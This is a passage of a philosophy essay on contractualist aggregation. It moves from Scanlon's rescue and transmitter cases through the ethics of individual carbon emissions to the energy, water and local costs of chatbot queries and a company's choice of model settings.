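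Scanlon's earlier solution used the number of people to break ties. If a rescuer could save either one person or two, one of the two could object to a principle that permitted saving the one, because under that principle the rescuer would decide as if the objector weren't there. Michael Otsuka pointed out that this objection isn't a further personal reason, and Scanlon now agrees.

The new account starts from the fact that one person's reasons can add up. Scanlon imagines a father deciding whether to stay at work and revise a paper. His wife wants help with a project, and his daughter wants an audience while she practises her music. Even if neither request alone is a good enough reason to leave, the two together might be.

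The stranger alone on his rock is in a similar position. He has a strong personal reason to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save the other five. But he also has to take into account that each of the five wants to live, which gives him five reasons not to reject it. These reasons add up as the father's do. Scanlon borrows from Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar the idea that equally strong reasons counterbalance one another. One of the five reasons counterbalances the stranger's own, which leaves four against rejecting the principle, so he can't reasonably reject it.

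This shows that the rescuer may save the five. It is harder to show that a rescuer must save the larger group. Suppose that A, B and C are on one rock and W, X, Y and Z are on the other. To show that it would be wrong to save the three, a contractualist has to find someone who could reject a principle permitting it. Scanlon's argument goes as follows:

1. W can reject the principle only because of what it would mean for her. She can't add the deaths of X, Y and Z to her own complaint, because they aren't her personal reasons.
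2. The reasons of A, B and C all count against her rejecting it, because they would drown if the rescuer had to save the larger group.
3. But X, Y and Z would live. Their reasons reduce the cost of rejecting the principle, and they counterbalance those of A, B and C.
4. W's own reason to live is left over, with nothing to counterbalance it, so it is sufficient for rejecting the principle.

The same argument works for X, Y and Z, so a rescuer who saved the smaller group would wrong each of the four. The others on W's rock do not strengthen her reason to live, but they make it sufficient by reducing the loss involved in acting on it.

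Scanlon describes the result as an asymmetry. Reasons against rejecting a principle add up, because the person considering whether to reject it has to weigh them all, whereas reasons for rejecting it don't, because they belong to different people.

A critic might ask why one extra person should settle the matter. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that treating people as equals is not enough to show that more people count for more. He thinks the balancing argument also needs what social choice theorists call positive responsiveness, roughly that if two options are tied, extra support for one makes it win. Someone who preferred a lottery that gave the larger group better odds would reject that assumption but still give each person's presence some effect.

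### What the passengers can object to

Everyone on the rocks stands to lose the same thing. Scanlon says that when losses differ in size, we need equivalences between them, such as how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death. He knows of no satisfactory general account of these equivalences. Suppose that a thousand one-minute delays counterbalance Nora's hour of editing.

Nora can't reasonably reject a ban on stopping the trains. Her hour is a reason to reject it, but the million delays are reasons not to, and they add up to far more than she has at stake. This improves on pairwise comparison, under which she could reasonably have rejected the ban.

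But Nora acts wrongly only if somebody can reject a principle that permits what she does. Scanlon writes that groups of lesser reasons "would not count as reasons for rejecting a principle", even when together they are equivalent to one stronger reason. This might seem to mean that we can use the passengers' delays to defend a principle that forbids stopping the trains, but not to reject one that permits it. If so, Nora may stop the trains, however many passengers she delays.

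Scanlon's argument about the rocks suggests otherwise. Suppose Paul, one of the passengers, objects to the permission only because he will lose a minute. If he rejects it, Nora loses her hour, but 999,999 other passengers are spared a delay. Sparing a thousand of them is enough to counterbalance Nora's hour. Nothing then weighs against Paul's own minute, so that minute is enough to reject the permission. Every other passenger can argue the same way, and none of them has complained of anyone else's loss.

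This seems the better way to extend Scanlon's account. His argument doesn't depend on W having as much at stake as A. Once X, Y and Z have counterbalanced A, B and C, a much weaker personal reason would break the tie. The asymmetry is therefore a weaker restriction than it looks, since it requires only that somebody have a personal reason to reject the principle, however slight, such as losing a minute. If an act leaves everyone exactly as they would have been anyway, as the second bullet does when another gunman is certain to fire, its effects don't give anyone even a slight personal reason to reject the principle.

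The asymmetry also doesn't protect Jones. He wants to reject a principle that lets the company leave the transmitter on, so the viewers' reasons count against his rejecting it, and reasons of that kind add up. With enough viewers, their combined reasons would be too strong for him to reject the principle. Scanlon now needs another way to protect him.

### When small losses are relevant

Scanlon's answer is that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. Their relevance depends on how serious the loss is, what the decision is, and how the people concerned are related. He considers a version of the Transmitter Room in which the company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and some have paid for it. The case then resembles one in which someone must decide whether to break a promise in order to help a third party. Scanlon thinks that Jones's pain is clearly sufficient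 reason to disappoint the viewers. The company therefore no longer owes them an uninterrupted match, so there are no such claims to add up. Following Victor Tadros, he describes the viewers' reasons as disabled rather than outweighed.

The same reasons do count when the company schedules routine maintenance. It still has obligations to its viewers, so it should choose a time when few people are watching. Scanlon adds that if even the claims of paying customers can't justify leaving Jones in pain, the momentary enjoyment of unrelated strangers can't either.

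This account treats Nora's case differently from Jones's. Her passengers have paid for their journeys, and a wish to avoid some editing doesn't release the railway from what it owes them, any more than routine maintenance releases the television company. Their delays are therefore relevant, and together they are decisive. If someone were lying in agony on the track, the same delays would not be relevant, and the controller should stop the trains even if ten million people were waiting.

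These are the right results, but to get them Scanlon has to accept that whether an interest is relevant is "broadly speaking a moral question". He sees no circularity when contractualism itself can answer that question, as it can when someone has given an assurance, but he admits that it may not always be able to. Passengers who had been promised nothing would be a harder case.

Other philosophers have tried to say more about which losses to count. They defend forms of limited aggregation, on which weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one only if each is close enough to it in weight. On such a view, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

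Zhang argues that limited aggregation is compatible with the individualist restriction. The restriction applies to how a rule for settling conflicts is justified, so only individuals' personal reasons can support such a rule. But individuals may have personal reasons to want a rule that takes numbers into account. Zhang criticises Scanlon's 1998 book for invoking relevance without explaining it. Like Tadros, he thinks that a headache stops counting altogether when someone's life is at stake, so he doesn't have to explain how one death could outweigh a billion headaches.

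In *One-by-One*, Steuwer (2020) draws on Alex Voorhoeve's work to propose a test for relevance. A weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one only if the person who has it, with the usual partiality towards herself, could permissibly put it first. A person may not let a stranger die to avoid her own headache, so she can't complain when a rescuer who has no special concern for her saves the stranger instead. But she may save herself from paraplegia even if a stranger dies as a result, so that claim is relevant, and enough claims like it can outweigh the stranger's.

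Limited aggregation is more complicated when the people on one side have very different amounts at stake. One example is a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's headache. If relevance depends only on which claims are directly compared, the two lives balance and the headache decides who is saved. Steuwer places Tadros among those who assess relevance locally in roughly this way. He keeps the local test himself but adds that a trivial claim may not be decisive if it is irrelevant to the strongest claim on the other side. He thinks it would be disrespectful to tell a dying person that she was not saved because of someone else's headache.

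Under Steuwer's test, the passengers' delays count against Nora's hour if a passenger may refuse to give up a minute to save her that hour. Most people would probably say he may refuse, though refusing would be ungenerous. They would not let him refuse to give up a minute for somebody in Jones's position.

But Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, objects that Voorhoeve's method creates a spurious correlation between favouring aggregation and egoism. Suppose morality is more demanding than most people think, so that each of us must give up a minute whenever it would save a stranger an hour. Under the test, each passenger's minute would then be irrelevant to Nora's hour, and a million of them would count for nothing. Oddly, the more people had to do for one another, the less a crowd could object to someone like Nora. Steuwer might reply that his cases are about whom to rescue,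 whereas Nora takes time that the passengers already have. That would explain why they can object to her, but he would then need a different test of relevance for losses that people impose on others.

### Does contractualism still differ from adding everything up?

Fried, who wrote before Scanlon's latest revision, doubts that contractualists can avoid aggregation in ordinary life. Her main concern is risk. In 1998, Scanlon held that we should interrupt the match to rescue Jones, but that a company may build new transmission towers to improve reception if it takes adequate precautions, even though some of the workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Fried thinks the real difference between the two cases is that we know in advance that Jones will suffer.

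She presents contractualists with a dilemma about what people know when they consider a principle. If they know how things will turn out for them, then whoever will be badly hurt can reject almost any useful activity, a result Broome called "moral gridlock". If they know only their prospects, and everyone's prospects are about the same, each person will favour roughly the principle with the best total result.

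A variation on the train case shows how the total loss becomes relevant again. Suppose that delaying a million passengers would save one of them, though nobody knows which, from an accident that would cost her fifty years of life. Fifty years is about 26 million minutes, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 26 minutes. A passenger who cares only about her expected time would accept a delay of one minute but refuse a delay of half an hour. Comparing the passengers' total delay with the fifty years gives the same answers.

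According to Fried, contractualists usually reason from prospects when they don't know who will suffer, and refuse to count numbers only when they do know. Since people nearly always act under uncertainty, she calls the remaining cases "just a luxury concession to our nonaggregationist intuitions". She accepts that contractualists have a real alternative where some people can see in advance that they face worse prospects than others, such as the residents of a poor town chosen for a toxic waste dump. But a million passengers who each lose a minute can't make that complaint.

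Scanlon concedes that his new account narrows the gap between contractualism and utilitarianism. On the reading that lets Paul reject the permission, the two views agree about Nora. They still disagree about Jones, because a utilitarian has no obvious reason to treat the viewers' enjoyment as irrelevant. Fried's objection that any threshold of this kind is arbitrary also applies here. If an hour of pain is serious enough for special protection, she asks, why not 59 minutes? We can construct a series of cases, from Jones's agony to Nora's editing, in which the person who needs the trains to stop has slightly less at stake each time. If relevance is all or nothing, then somewhere in the series only a twinge separates a case in which the controller should stop the trains however many people are on them from one in which a large enough number of passengers makes stopping them wrong.

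## Carbon emissions: a Sunday drive and a chatbot query

The best-known example in the debate about individual emissions comes from the American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who imagines driving a petrol-hungry sport utility vehicle on a fine Sunday afternoon just for pleasure. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he goes through the moral principles that might make the drive wrong and finds none that shows individuals are obliged to reduce their emissions. He thinks that governments should act on climate change and that citizens should press them to, but that a citizen who presses them may still go for the drive.

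His main reason is that climate change would be just as bad if he stayed at home. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river already swollen by heavy rain. The river floods, but the quart does not cause the flood. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defend the same conclusion and add that dangerous climate change is emergent, meaning that a large quantity of gas produces it although no single molecule produces any part of it, just as oil is slimy although none of its molecules is. If they are right, the driver is in one of Parfit's flat valleys, where one person's choice changes nothing, and nobody can complain about what he does.

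### A small chance of a large harm

In *Climate harms*, Cullity (2019) argues that this can't be true of every emission. Climate change kills people, and deaths don't come in fractions. A warmer world also has extra storms and epidemics, not just slightly stronger versions of the same ones. If we could add greenhouse gas a little at a time and compare what happens with and without each addition, we might usually find no extra harm. But if we never found any, climate change would do no harm at all.

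Harm might therefore rise in steps. Or, because weather is chaotic, some emissions might set off storms and others prevent them, with the bad effects outnumbering the good ones overall. Cullity thinks it makes no moral difference which is correct, since the driver risks other people's lives in both cases.

The usual way to measure that chance is to suppose that every *n*th drive triggers a harm of size *H*, and that a driver has no idea where his own drive falls in the sequence. His chance of triggering the harm is 1/*n*, so the expected harm of his drive is *H*/*n*, which is also the average harm per drive. If that average stays the same, the size of *n* doesn't matter, because a larger *n* makes his drive less likely to trigger harm but makes the harm it might trigger proportionally larger.

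Alastair Norcross applied this reasoning to chicken farming. Suppose the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and then breeds 250,000 fewer birds a year. Each person has a one-in-10,000 chance of making the difference, so giving up chicken spares an expected 25 birds a year, the number that Norcross's average consumer eats. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes Norcross's passage before criticising it.

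Lawford-Smith (2016), in *Difference-Making and Individuals’ Climate-Related Obligations*, considers what the climate thresholds might be. Some are very large. At some temperature the Siberian permafrost will release much of the 1,600 billion tons of carbon it stores, and at some point the Amazon will start emitting carbon instead of absorbing it. If these were the only thresholds, a driver would be like a voter in a national election. But Lawford-Smith thinks there are probably many small ones too. A little less gas might delay a tornado by an hour or shift its path slightly. She accepts that some emissions then make no difference. If the next small threshold is one ton away, for example, the kilograms before it are harmless. Since nobody knows where the thresholds are, she too relies on expected effects.

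Cullity mentions an objection to the whole approach. If one driver's emission triggers a step, someone else's would have triggered it a moment later, so no emission makes a difference. But if one person stays at home, every later step comes slightly later and the final total is one drive smaller, so there is still a chance that the world never reaches the last step.

### When the chance is much smaller than one in *n*

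Budolfson objects that 1/*n* is the right probability only for someone with no evidence about where the threshold is. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest cheaply and burns them in his stove. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. Anyone who has seen Richard's sales records knows that the chance of buying exactly the 18,001st shirt is close to zero. A simple calculation that ignored those records would give each purchase a one-in-5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts, or about one more shirt on average.

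The unsold shirts act as a buffer between the customer and the printer. Budolfson thinks that most supply chains have buffers, such as meat that goes out of date in the shop, and that their reliability matters rather than their size. He points out an awkward consequence for utilitarians, that factory farmers could make buying their chickens permissible by deliberately breeding and wasting more of them. He also applies the argument to electricity. The power company can't measure the effect of one person switching off the lights, so he thinks the expected effect on generation is closer to zero than to the average.

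*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post by Chappell, replies that a buffer excuses groups as well as individuals. If a thousand of Richard's customers stopped buying, he would still print 20,000 shirts, so the group's sacrifice would be as pointless as one person's, and there would be no conflict between what each should do and what they should all do. This is right about groups too small to exceed the buffer, but the debate is about harms that a much larger group could prevent, and there the conflict remains. A contractualist who asks what would happen if people generally accepted a principle is considering a group of that size. Buffers therefore weaken complaints about a single act more than complaints about a principle that permits everyone to act that way.

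Budolfson's objection is also weaker for the Sunday drive than for T-shirts. Exhaust goes straight from the car into the air, with no warehouse in between. And no records show how far the atmosphere is from the next small threshold, whereas Richard's customers know his sales. In a draft about emissions, Budolfson defends the view that people needn't do what they know to be both burdensome and futile, but a driver doesn't know that staying at home would be futile. Electricity is an intermediate case. Power companies can't burn their surplus as a T-shirt seller can, and the energy a lamp uses has to come from somewhere. As Lawford-Smith says of emissions, an effect too small for current instruments to measure may still be real.

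A different reason for doubt is that someone else might emit whatever the driver saves. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) calls this pre-emption and illustrates it with Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George refuses, another chemist will do the same work, so his refusal saves nobody, even though the work makes a large difference.

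Venkatesh describes two ways in which pre-emption could happen with carbon. If people are going to burn all the fossil fuel there is, somebody else will later burn any petrol left in the pump today. And under a cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms buy a limited number of permits to emit, firms that need fewer permits leave more for others. Venkatesh doesn't think pre-emption cancels the whole benefit of cutting back, because some fuel may stay in the ground and many emissions need no permit. He concludes that cutting one's emissions by a tonne probably cuts the world's by less than a tonne.

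### Estimates of the harm one person does

Several philosophers have tried to put a number on one person's expected harm. Cullity multiplies the total harm from the emissions of one lifetime, *H*, by one person's share of those emissions, *P*. To estimate *H*, he begins with a report that climate change caused 300,000 deaths in 2010 and seriously affected 325 million people, meaning that they needed emergency help or that it significantly compromised their livelihoods. He then makes three assumptions:

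- Carbon dioxide stabilises at 470 parts per million and temperatures at 1.8°C above the pre-industrial level.
- Deaths continue to rise with temperature as they did between 2000 and 2010, which gives 540,000 a year, and serious effects rise in proportion.
- These effects last a thousand years.

The total is 540 million deaths and 585 billion serious effects. Someone in a high-emitting country produces about one two-billionth of the world's emissions, so the expected harm of their lifetime emissions is about a quarter of a death and 290 serious effects.

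Cullity considers this a lower bound, because the original figures omit many kinds of harm and the second degree of warming will probably do more damage than the first. But the calculation also raises the estimate by counting all the harm from 1.8°C of warming, some of which comes from gas that people emitted before the person in question was born.

In *How much harm does each of us do?*, Broome (2021) counts only the shortening of lives and finds that the result depends greatly on how the world responds. He criticises John Nolt's earlier estimate that an average American's emissions will kill or seriously harm two people, because Nolt assumes without argument that today's emitters will kill or seriously harm 4 per cent of the world's population.

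| Estimate | Emissions | Expected harm | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolt | An average American's | Two people killed or seriously harmed | 4 per cent of people suffer such harm |
| Cullity | A lifetime's, in a high-emitting country | A quarter of a death and 290 serious effects | Effects continue for 1,000 years |
| Broome | An average American's | Six or seven years of life | A very weak response to climate change |
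| Broome | An average American's | Half a year of life | A moderately strong response |

Broome also estimates the expected harm of a single drive in a sport utility vehicle at $1. Venkatesh argues that pre-emption makes the true figure lower. Even at $1, a driver who gets more than a dollar's worth of pleasure from the drive could claim that it does more good than harm.

These estimates add up harm to different people, which the individualist restriction forbids, since no single person suffers a quarter of a death. If a hundred billion people live during Cullity's thousand years, one person's lifetime emissions add about one in 400 billion to each person's risk of being killed by climate change. Cullity puts the cost of offsetting one's emissions at about $500 a year. If we compare only the emitter's complaint about that cost with one person's complaint about the added risk, the emitter's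 is much stronger.

But if a principle permits everyone to emit without offsetting, then on Cullity's figures each of the hundred billion people faces a risk of death of about one in 185 and suffers nearly six serious effects on average. Their complaint is far stronger than that of someone who loses $500 a year. So if the people who will suffer are in a position to complain, a contractualist can condemn the permission, as with paint in the river.

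### Suikkanen's two futures

In *Contractualism and Climate Change*, Suikkanen compares the principles in detail. He imagines a planet much like Earth, where carbon dioxide reached 430 parts per million in 2010, and contrasts two futures that differ in the policies everyone accepts.

Under the Do Nothing Policy, people go on as before. By 2100 carbon dioxide has reached 700 parts per million and the average temperature has risen from 14.6°C to 19°C. Many people starve, catch malaria, lose their homes or fight over scarce resources. Under the Mitigation Policy, people cut emissions to more than 60 per cent below their 1990 level within fifteen years. The temperature peaks at 16.6°C and then slowly falls. People fly and drive only when they must, eat little meat, may not have many children and have fewer careers to choose from.

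Someone who loses her home to a hurricane has a stronger complaint than someone who can't fly on holiday. But some people die of heatstroke even under the Mitigation Policy, so a person who dies under the Do Nothing Policy can't claim that nobody would bear such a heavy burden under the Mitigation Policy. Suikkanen therefore pairs each severely burdened person under the Mitigation Policy with an equally burdened person under the Do Nothing Policy. More people bear severe burdens under the Do Nothing Policy, so some of them are left without a partner, and they can reject that policy.

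The argument uses numbers, but only to break ties between equal burdens. People are left over only because more of them suffer severely under the Do Nothing Policy, so this isn't quite pairwise comparison. Suikkanen also seems to underestimate some burdens of mitigation. For example, he would restrict air conditioning even in hot regions, which could kill people. His method can deal with this, since the people at risk could reject the restriction in favour of a version of the policy that exempted them.

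The method protects small groups in a way that adding up preferences doesn't. Suikkanen imagines warming that would affect only northern North America. It would make life a little more comfortable for 32 million Canadians but destroy the hunting that a small Inuit population depends on. If enough Canadians benefited, a utilitarian would allow the warming. Suikkanen compares one Inuit hunter's loss with one Canadian's milder winter and concludes that people should prevent the warming.

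He applies the same test to the costs of mitigation. He thinks polluters should pay most of them, partly because this discourages pollution, and that the wealthy should pay some of the rest. Intrapersonal aggregation allows the poorest to reject an equal charge on everyone, because each of them would bear it on top of poverty.

If the Mitigation Policy is the one nobody can reasonably reject, the Sunday drive is wrong, because the policy allows driving only for essential travel. It is harder to say what the driver should do when hardly anyone follows such a policy. On Scanlon's revised account, the driver would first have to help establish one.

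### People who would never have existed

Many of the people in one of Suikkanen's two futures would not exist in the other, because a climate policy, like the energy policy in Parfit's example, affects who is born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Parfit calls the policy that suits the community's present members "the selfish policy."

Parfit infers that the selfish policy imposes no burden on later people, since their lives are worth living and they wouldn't have existed without it. The people who would have lived under the better policy would have had better lives, but they never exist, and he thinks we can't appeal to objections from merely possible people. So nobody seems able to reject a principle that permits the selfish policy.

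His repair is to drop the impersonalist restriction, so that people who do exist can appeal to their impartial reasons to care how well things go. He denies that this would turn Scanlon's theory into consequentialism. In most cases people could still appeal directly to the effects on their own well-being, and someone who faced a great burden could reject a principle even if imposing the burden would make the outcome better.

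The repair is hard to accept for anyone attracted to a person-affecting view. It gives up the claim that an act is wrong only if some individual has a sufficient complaint about it on her own behalf. It also requires a way to weigh the badness of an outcome against a personal complaint. Suppose the better energy policy would put a coal miner out of work for good. Parfit doesn't say how much worse the world a century from now would have to be without the policy to outweigh her complaint. And if badness depends on total suffering, small losses to very many people add up again, which the individualist restriction was meant to prevent.

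Suikkanen avoids the problem differently. On his view, malaria can count as a burden even if it doesn't leave anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been. So a woman who catches malaria in 2100 under the Do Nothing Policy can object to that policy because of her illness. We compare her burden with the burdens of whoever lives under the Mitigation Policy, even though they are different people.

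This keeps complaints individual, an advantage over Parfit's repair. But it too abandons the person-affecting view, since the woman objects to a policy that was not worse for her. Parfit would ask why she should want to reject the policy that gave her a life she is glad to have. Suikkanen's best reply is that complaints in Scanlon's theory are generic, and anyone has reason to object to malaria. He also has to avoid the conclusion that an empty future would be best because nobody in it would bear any burden. He says he can explain why people could reject principles that lead to very small populations.

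Suikkanen must also explain why anyone alive now should care about objections from people they will never meet. Contractualists usually say that we have reason to avoid wrongdoing because it is valuable to stand in a relationship of mutual recognition with others, but we cannot have this relationship with people born after we die. Suikkanen answers that someone who ignores future people, who will have the same capacities as us, must value us only because we happen to exist now, and that we would therefore have reason to keep our distance from that person.

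This problem does not arise for people who are already alive. A five-year-old exists whatever climate policy her country adopts next year, and she may live with its effects for sixty or seventy years, so she has an ordinary complaint. But nearly all the harm in Cullity's thousand-year estimate falls on people whose parents have not yet met. The problem may even arise for a single drive. If weather is chaotic enough for one drive to cause a storm decades later, the drive will probably also have changed who was born in the meantime, including the storm's victims.

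### A billion queries a day

According to ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog, here's what you can do* (2026), "every online query is increasing our environmental footprint" and making climate change and water shortages worse. Sinnott-Armstrong denied that the Sunday drive makes climate change worse, even though it emits much more carbon than a query.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues 2025) gives the most detailed figures from a large AI company. It measures the electricity Google used to run its Gemini assistant, including processors, memory, idle reserve machines, and overheads such as cooling. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.26 millilitres of water and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, less than a television uses in nine seconds. A narrower method, similar to those of some earlier studies, would have given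 0.10 watt-hours. *Every AI Answer Has a Physical Cost. How Large Is It Really?* (Laurent 2026) reports Google's carbon figure, 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt.

Google's water figure covers cooling at its data centres. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports researchers' objection that the figure would be far higher if it included the water that power plants use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) supplies factors for a rough check, assuming that generating a kilowatt-hour consumes 1.29 litres of water and emits 0.332 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At those rates, the power plants add 0.31 millilitres of water to each prompt, which slightly more than doubles Google's figure. Each prompt also emits 0.08 grams of carbon dioxide, compared with Google's 0.03, partly because Google's figure includes credit for the clean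 energy it buys.

| | One median prompt | A billion a day | A year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | 240 MWh | 88 GWh |
| Water at the data centre | 0.26 mL | 260,000 litres | 95 million litres |
| Water including power plants | 0.57 mL | 570,000 litres | 208 million litres |
| Carbon, Google's figure | 0.03 g | 30 tonnes | 11,000 tonnes |
| Carbon, at 0.332 kg per kWh | 0.08 g | 80 tonnes | 29,000 tonnes |

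Multiplying a median this way probably underestimates the total, because a few very long requests can raise the average well above the median. Laurent notes that energy use also depends on the model and on whether it produces text, images or video. Other estimates differ widely. The French company Mistral's life-cycle assessment found 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a typical 400-token answer, or about a page of text. The carbon figure is 38 times Google's. Elsworth and colleagues also exclude the energy for training models, external networks and users' devices, but they found that the median Gemini prompt's energy use had fallen by a factor of 33 in one year.

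Chatbot prompts are only a small part of what data centres do. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. That is nearly 5,000 times what a billion median Gemini prompts a day would use in a year. At 0.332 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, generating that electricity would emit about 138 million tonnes, or 0.4 per cent of the 36 billion tonnes that Cullity gives as the annual total.

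Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a Sunday drive that uses five litres emits the same amount as 140,000 to 380,000 median prompts. If that drive does a dollar's worth of expected harm, as Broome estimates, a billion prompts do between $2,600 and $7,000 worth. By Cullity's figures, a billion prompts a day for a year emit as much as ten to twenty-five people in a high-emitting country do in their lifetimes, which corresponds to between two and seven deaths over the next thousand years.

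Budolfson's buffers also reduce the expected effect of one more prompt. The idle machines Google keeps in reserve are like Richard's unsold T-shirts, since they draw power whether or not anyone sends another prompt. But the processors do extra work for each prompt, so the reserve doesn't absorb all of the prompt's effect.

Two to seven deaths still matter to a contractualist. But if we judge the principle by people's prospects, permitting chatbot use for everyday convenience adds almost nothing to anyone's risk, even with a billion prompts a day. Under a ban, some users would lose a great deal of time each year. The permission therefore looks much easier to defend than permission to pour paint into the river.

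But this argument is too easy, because a well-off person could use it to defend almost all of her lifetime emissions, from the Sunday drive to the heated towel rail, by considering each part separately. A principle that permitted all of those emissions together would be open to a strong complaint. A better principle would limit each person's total emissions and let people choose how to use their share, as Suikkanen's Mitigation Policy must do when it distributes the emissions that remain. A chatbot query would then be permissible, but it would count against the person's allowance, using less than a tenth of a gram of it. The same accounting would apply to a company that trained a large model.

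### People who live near the data centre

Data centres also affect people whose complaints don't depend on thresholds or on future generations. Ines has lived on the edge of a dry valley for thirty years when a company builds a data centre 200 metres from her house. Its cooling fans run all night, and she can no longer sleep with the windows open. Without the data centre she would still have existed and would have slept better, and she can say exactly what is wrong. Contractualism handles ordinary complaints like hers best.

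Suppose the company could install quieter fans by charging each user a few cents more a year. No user's complaint against paying that is comparable to Ines's complaint against years of bad sleep, however many users there are. If the only remedy were to close the data centre, we would have to consider what people used it for. Patients at a hospital that relied on it might have stronger complaints than hers.

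Local water use can be serious even at five drops per prompt. If the company answered a billion prompts a day from this one valley, it would consume 260,000 litres a day, as much as 1,700 people use at home at 150 litres each. Few people would notice this in a wet region, but in a dry summer it could empty this valley's wells, and households left without water could reject a principle that let the company take it. Power plants consume water wherever they are located, so their use may give rise to complaints elsewhere.

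Higher electricity bills fall between local and diffuse harms. Suppose the data centre needs new power lines and the utility charges every customer two dollars a month for twenty years to pay for them. Each payment is trivial, but the same households make all 240, so each household can complain of losing $480. They can also object to being charged for lines that someone else needed. For a poor household, the charge adds to other burdens, as in Suikkanen's argument about the costs of mitigation.

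These complaints are against the company's decisions about where to build, how to cool the machines and who pays for the power lines. They have little force against someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. One more query doesn't make the fans louder or raise anyone's bill, and the person asking doesn't know where the data center is.

The company may emit more carbon by saving the valley's water. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* assumes a closed-loop cooling system, which consumes no water on site, but such systems often need more electricity than ones that cool by evaporation. If we compare complaints pairwise and consider one data centre at a time, a household whose well runs dry always has a stronger complaint than anyone harmed by the extra carbon, because the household loses more. If every company made the same choice, a contractualist would have to compare the household's complaint with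 those of people harmed by all the extra carbon combined.

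## One model, billions of answers: whose act is it?

The company behind a chatbot decides how it answers and where to build the data centres, and both decisions can affect people who never use the chatbot. Suppose the company makes the chatbot give every answer as a short video clip instead of text. Each clip slows down a network that a billion people use, delaying each of them by a millionth of a second. The chatbot gives a billion answers a day, so each person loses a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, every day.

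The act that harms them could be a user's request, the assistant's reply or the company's choice of setting. Parfit and Scanlon developed their arguments for people who act separately, so any verdict about the clips extends their views.

### From one request to one setting

Pia asks the assistant for a soup recipe. Her request delays each other person on the network by a millionth of a second, which nobody could notice. Spiekermann, citing Chrisoula Andreou, points out that we can sometimes deal with imperceptible effects by counting many of a person's small acts as one larger act. A short pleasure drive may do no perceptible harm even if a year of the same person's emissions does. This doesn't help with torturers who each press a button only once, or with Pia. If she asks one question a day for sixty years, her requests together delay each other person by about a fiftieth of a second.

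These numbers stay the same if we treat the reply as the act, but we then have to ask whether Pia, the company or the model performs it.

The company's choice has a much larger effect, because one decision fixes the format of every reply. The company is like one of the old-style torturers, who can't excuse a thousand turns of the dial by considering them one at a time. Spiekermann describes a strict way to judge acts by their consequences, which is to hold everyone else's acts fixed and ask what difference this one makes. This test is attractive because people answer only for what they control. By this test, Pia does nothing that anyone could feel. The company's act does make a difference, because if it switched to text while the billion requests stayed the same, each person would get back 17 minutes a day, or about a hundred hours a year.

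Giving the company's act a larger description isn't a trick to make it seem more serious, because somebody at the company chose clips and could have chosen text. We could also describe Pia's request as part of everyone's use of chatbots, but she doesn't decide how everyone uses them. Nor could the company escape by introducing the clips over a thousand updates, each adding one second to the daily delay, because it would still be the one turning the dial all thousand times.

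A single agent is not enough to make pairwise comparison work. For the man with a thousand cans of paint, the burden of a ban grew with every can, but the company's burden doesn't grow with every answer. If an engineer needs a week to switch the assistant to text, she needs that week whether it gives a thousand answers a day or a billion. Her one-time burden of forty hours is a weaker complaint than a burden of a hundred hours every year.

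The company may also lose money, but the individualist restriction applies to its side too. If switching to text would cut profits by $100 million a year, a million shareholders splitting the loss equally would each lose $100 a year. An employee who lost her job because of the switch would have a more serious complaint, perhaps stronger than that of anyone who loses 17 minutes a day. If so, pairwise comparison would let the clips continue for the sake of one job, the kind of result Parfit objected to in the case of Jack.

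Users may also benefit from the clips. If the clips save each user twenty minutes a day, but she also loses 17 minutes on the network, a ban would leave her only about three minutes a day worse off. Someone who never uses the assistant loses 17 minutes a day if the clips are allowed. Users would have the stronger complaint only if the clips saved each of them more than 33 minutes a day.

Murphy's objection that moral philosophers are not legislators is much weaker here, because a company that trains a model and chooses its settings is rather like a legislature. When it chooses clips, the result is a billion of them a day.

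### When each reply delays a different person

Now suppose each clip delays only one person, by a full second, and a different person each time, so a billion people lose one second each. The table compares this case with the original example and with a variant in which each clip delays one person by 17 minutes.

| What one reply costs | Each person's daily loss | Total daily loss | What a contractualist can appeal to |
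|---|---|---|---|
| A millionth of a second to each of a billion people | 17 minutes | 31,700 years | Each person's accumulated loss |
| One second to one person | 1 second | 32 years | Scanlon's newer way of counting people |
| 17 minutes to one person | 17 minutes | 31,700 years | Each person's loss from a single reply |

The cases in which everyone loses 17 minutes form what Parfit called a Glover Pair. He would have said that Pia has as strong a reason not to ask for her recipe when the loss is spread over a billion people as when it all falls on one stranger. A contractualist who refuses to add up different people's losses can't say this about Pia. But the company does the same thing to each person in both cases, so its choice is equally objectionable in both.

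When each person loses only a second, no one has a stronger complaint because a single company causes all the losses. No one bears the total, so the company is in the same position as Nora, the railway controller who delays a million passengers by a minute each. Pairwise comparison weighs the engineer's week against one person's lost second, so it doesn't require her to give up the week.

Scanlon's newer account, extended as in Nora's case, gives a better answer. Even if it took ten million lost seconds to counterbalance the engineer's week, people would lose far more than that in a single day of clips. Any one person's lost second is then enough reason to reject the permission, provided the seconds are relevant. They might not be relevant if the clips were needed to get urgent medical instructions to people who can't read.

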